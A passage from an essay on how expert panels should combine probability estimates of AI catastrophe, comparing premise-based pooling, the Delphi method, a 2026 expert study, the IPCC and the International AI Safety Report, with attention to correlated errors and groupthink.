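These results depend on members making independent errors and being able to judge each premise separately. Carlsmith's premises are hard to separate. Kokotajlo's 95% for disempowerment assumes the kind of disaster he expects, while Garfinkel's 50% for high-impact failures may be about a much milder kind. Multiplying the two estimates would mix their assumptions, as Froolow's simulation did. Asking each person for an overall estimate keeps their assumptions together, and a broad enough question can also cover routes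 to catastrophe that the premises leave out.

A group can also reach a true conclusion for the wrong reasons. Rabinowicz and Bovens (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, find that voting on the premises is clearly better for reaching a true conclusion without mistakes along the way. If only the conclusion matters, voting on it directly is sometimes, but not usually, more reliable. The reasons matter for a probability of catastrophe too, because a government that knows only the overall probability can't tell whether to spend money on alignment research or on emergency planning.

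*Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two* (Dietrich and List, 2017) develops a version for probabilities, in which a group first combines its members' probabilities for the basic events and then uses the results to constrain its probabilities for other events. Combining the premises first is probably better when each premise has its own specialists and they agree on what they are assuming. Otherwise it is safer to combine the members' overall estimates. A group should do both if it can. If the results are as far apart as 9.6% and 3.5%, its members should find out why before they publish either.

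### The Delphi method

RAND developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to combine experts' judgments without a meeting. An organiser sends the experts the same questions, and each answers alone and gives reasons. The organiser then shows them a summary of the answers and reasons, without names. They can revise their answers, and the process repeats for several rounds.

In an early trial, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000. By the fifth round, the highest was about twice the lowest, but nobody could check whether the later estimates were more accurate.

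Saeri and colleagues used this method for their June 2026 study of AI risks. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. They gave probabilities only for risks within their expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. This follows Ballantyne's advice to answer narrower questions.

It also makes the results harder to compare. If people tend to study the danger that worries them most, a possibility Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, then each risk is estimated by the people most worried about it. Relying too much on AI came eighth when all the experts could choose their top three concerns from the full list, but only 20th in the specialists' severity ratings.

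Nobody in this study was responsible for combining the estimates for each risk. The panel put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks, but Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If they all depended on the same cause, it could be as low as 10%. The risks also overlap, since an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count as both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

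The study's definition of a catastrophe is also much broader than extinction or a permanent loss of control. Hurricane Katrina did enough damage to qualify, and a worldwide collapse of democracy would also count. Saeri and colleagues admit that their thresholds may not be equally severe. The panel gave AI misalignment about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe in this sense, which someone could easily misquote as a 17% chance of an AI takeover.

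People can partly check the study's estimates by late 2030. If the estimates are right and current practices continue, about two of the 18 risks should have caused a catastrophe by then, on average. If none has, this will count against the panel, but not decisively, because the risks probably share causes.

### The IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) makes particular people responsible for more of the work of connecting different experts' findings. Its authors work in chapter teams, each with coordinating lead authors, and review editors make sure the authors respond to outside comments. Three working groups cover the physical science, the effects of climate change, and ways to reduce emissions. Other authors then combine the findings in a synthesis report, and governments approve its summary line by line.

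One of the IPCC's best-known mistakes was the claim, in its 2007 chapter on Asia, that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, which was far too soon. The chapter came from the working group on the effects of climate change, while most of the IPCC's glacier specialists were in the working group on physical science. The organisation had the knowledge to avoid the error, but that knowledge didn't get into the chapter.

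IPCC authors describe uncertainty in two ways. They rate their confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how well it agrees. They also use fixed terms for probabilities: "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. These terms prevent some misunderstandings, but a conclusion that depends on several "likely" steps may not itself be likely. If there are three steps and each is "likely" given the earlier ones, the conclusion's probability could be as low as 0.66³, or 29%.

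The IPCC gives overall figures for some questions that span several fields. In 2021 it judged that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely cause between 2 °C and 5 °C of warming in the long run. It based this range on physics, recent temperatures and evidence about ancient climates. The IPCC doesn't give a probability that climate change will destroy civilisation.

The IPCC also has a record that people can check. In 1990 it predicted that if emissions continued to grow, the world would warm by about 0.3 °C a decade, with a range of 0.2 °C to 0.5 °C. Warming since then has been a little over 0.2 °C a decade, which is within the range but below the central figure. This is good evidence that it can predict average temperatures, but weaker evidence that it can predict how societies will respond to them.

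In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) wants experts on AI to separate likelihood from evidence too. He suggests that they give three numbers that add up to one: how certain they are that a catastrophe will happen, how certain they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. An expert who answers 0.25, 0.75 and 0 claims to know a lot, while one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 admits to knowing almost nothing. Yet both sets can correspond to a probability of 25%, because in each the certainty that a catastrophe won't happen is three times the certainty that it will.

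This would make a panel's report more informative, since a minister might respond to the less certain expert by paying for research. But she may also have to decide now whether to delay an AI system, and she would still need some idea of the probability to do that.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is AI's nearest equivalent to the IPCC. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and a team of researchers writes it with advice from a panel of experts nominated by about 30 governments, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations. The latest edition came out in February 2026. According to Saeri and colleagues, the report covers threats ranging from algorithmic bias to a catastrophic loss of control.

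Bengio and the writers are responsible for how the report's chapters fit together, but they give no overall probability of extinction or permanent loss of control. The report describes experts as divided about how likely a loss of control is. This is accurate, and probably the most that such a varied group could agree on. But a minister who read the report to find out how large the danger is would have to combine the chapters herself, with less knowledge than the people who wrote them.

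Readers can soon check the report's claims about what AI systems can do, though those abilities change quickly. Bengio had to add a note to the first edition, in January 2025, because OpenAI announced the results of a much stronger model after the writers had finished. If the writers are right about AI's abilities over the next few years, that will be a reason to trust them on timelines, but not on disempowerment.

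### Shared blind spots and pressure to agree

A large panel is little better than a small one if its members make the same mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that the experts' errors in the June 2026 study had a correlation of 0.3. By the formula that reduced 241 language models to about 1.25 independent ones, the smallest group, with 34 experts, would be equivalent to about 3.1 independent experts, and the largest, with 163, to about 3.3. Adding a few people with different training would probably improve the estimate more than adding another hundred with the same training.

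Members may also keep their doubts to themselves. The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the word "groupthink" in 1972 with cases such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Some of Kennedy's advisers had doubted the invasion plan but didn't press their objections. Delphi's anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone important, but an expert who learns that nearly everyone else answered 5% may still move from 40% to 10% without hearing a good argument, just to avoid being the odd one out.

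A group that publishes only what it can agree on may also leave out the worst possibilities. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out the possibility that ice sheets would start flowing into the sea much faster, because the panel thought too little was known to put a number on it. The report explained this, but someone who saw only the range would have trusted the upper limit too much. A panel on AI could make the same mistake if its members agreed about fraud and cyberattacks but not about loss of control, and so gave figures only for the first two.

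In Hutchins's computer simulations, more communication sometimes made a group worse at its task. People who share their views too early may all adopt the first plausible interpretation. Members of an AI panel should therefore write down their own estimates and reasons before they talk, and the panel should publish those estimates alongside the final ones. If the estimates ranged from 0.1% to 60% before discussion and from 4% to 6% after it, and nobody had offered new evidence or a better argument, readers would have good reason to suspect that the members had mostly given in to each other.
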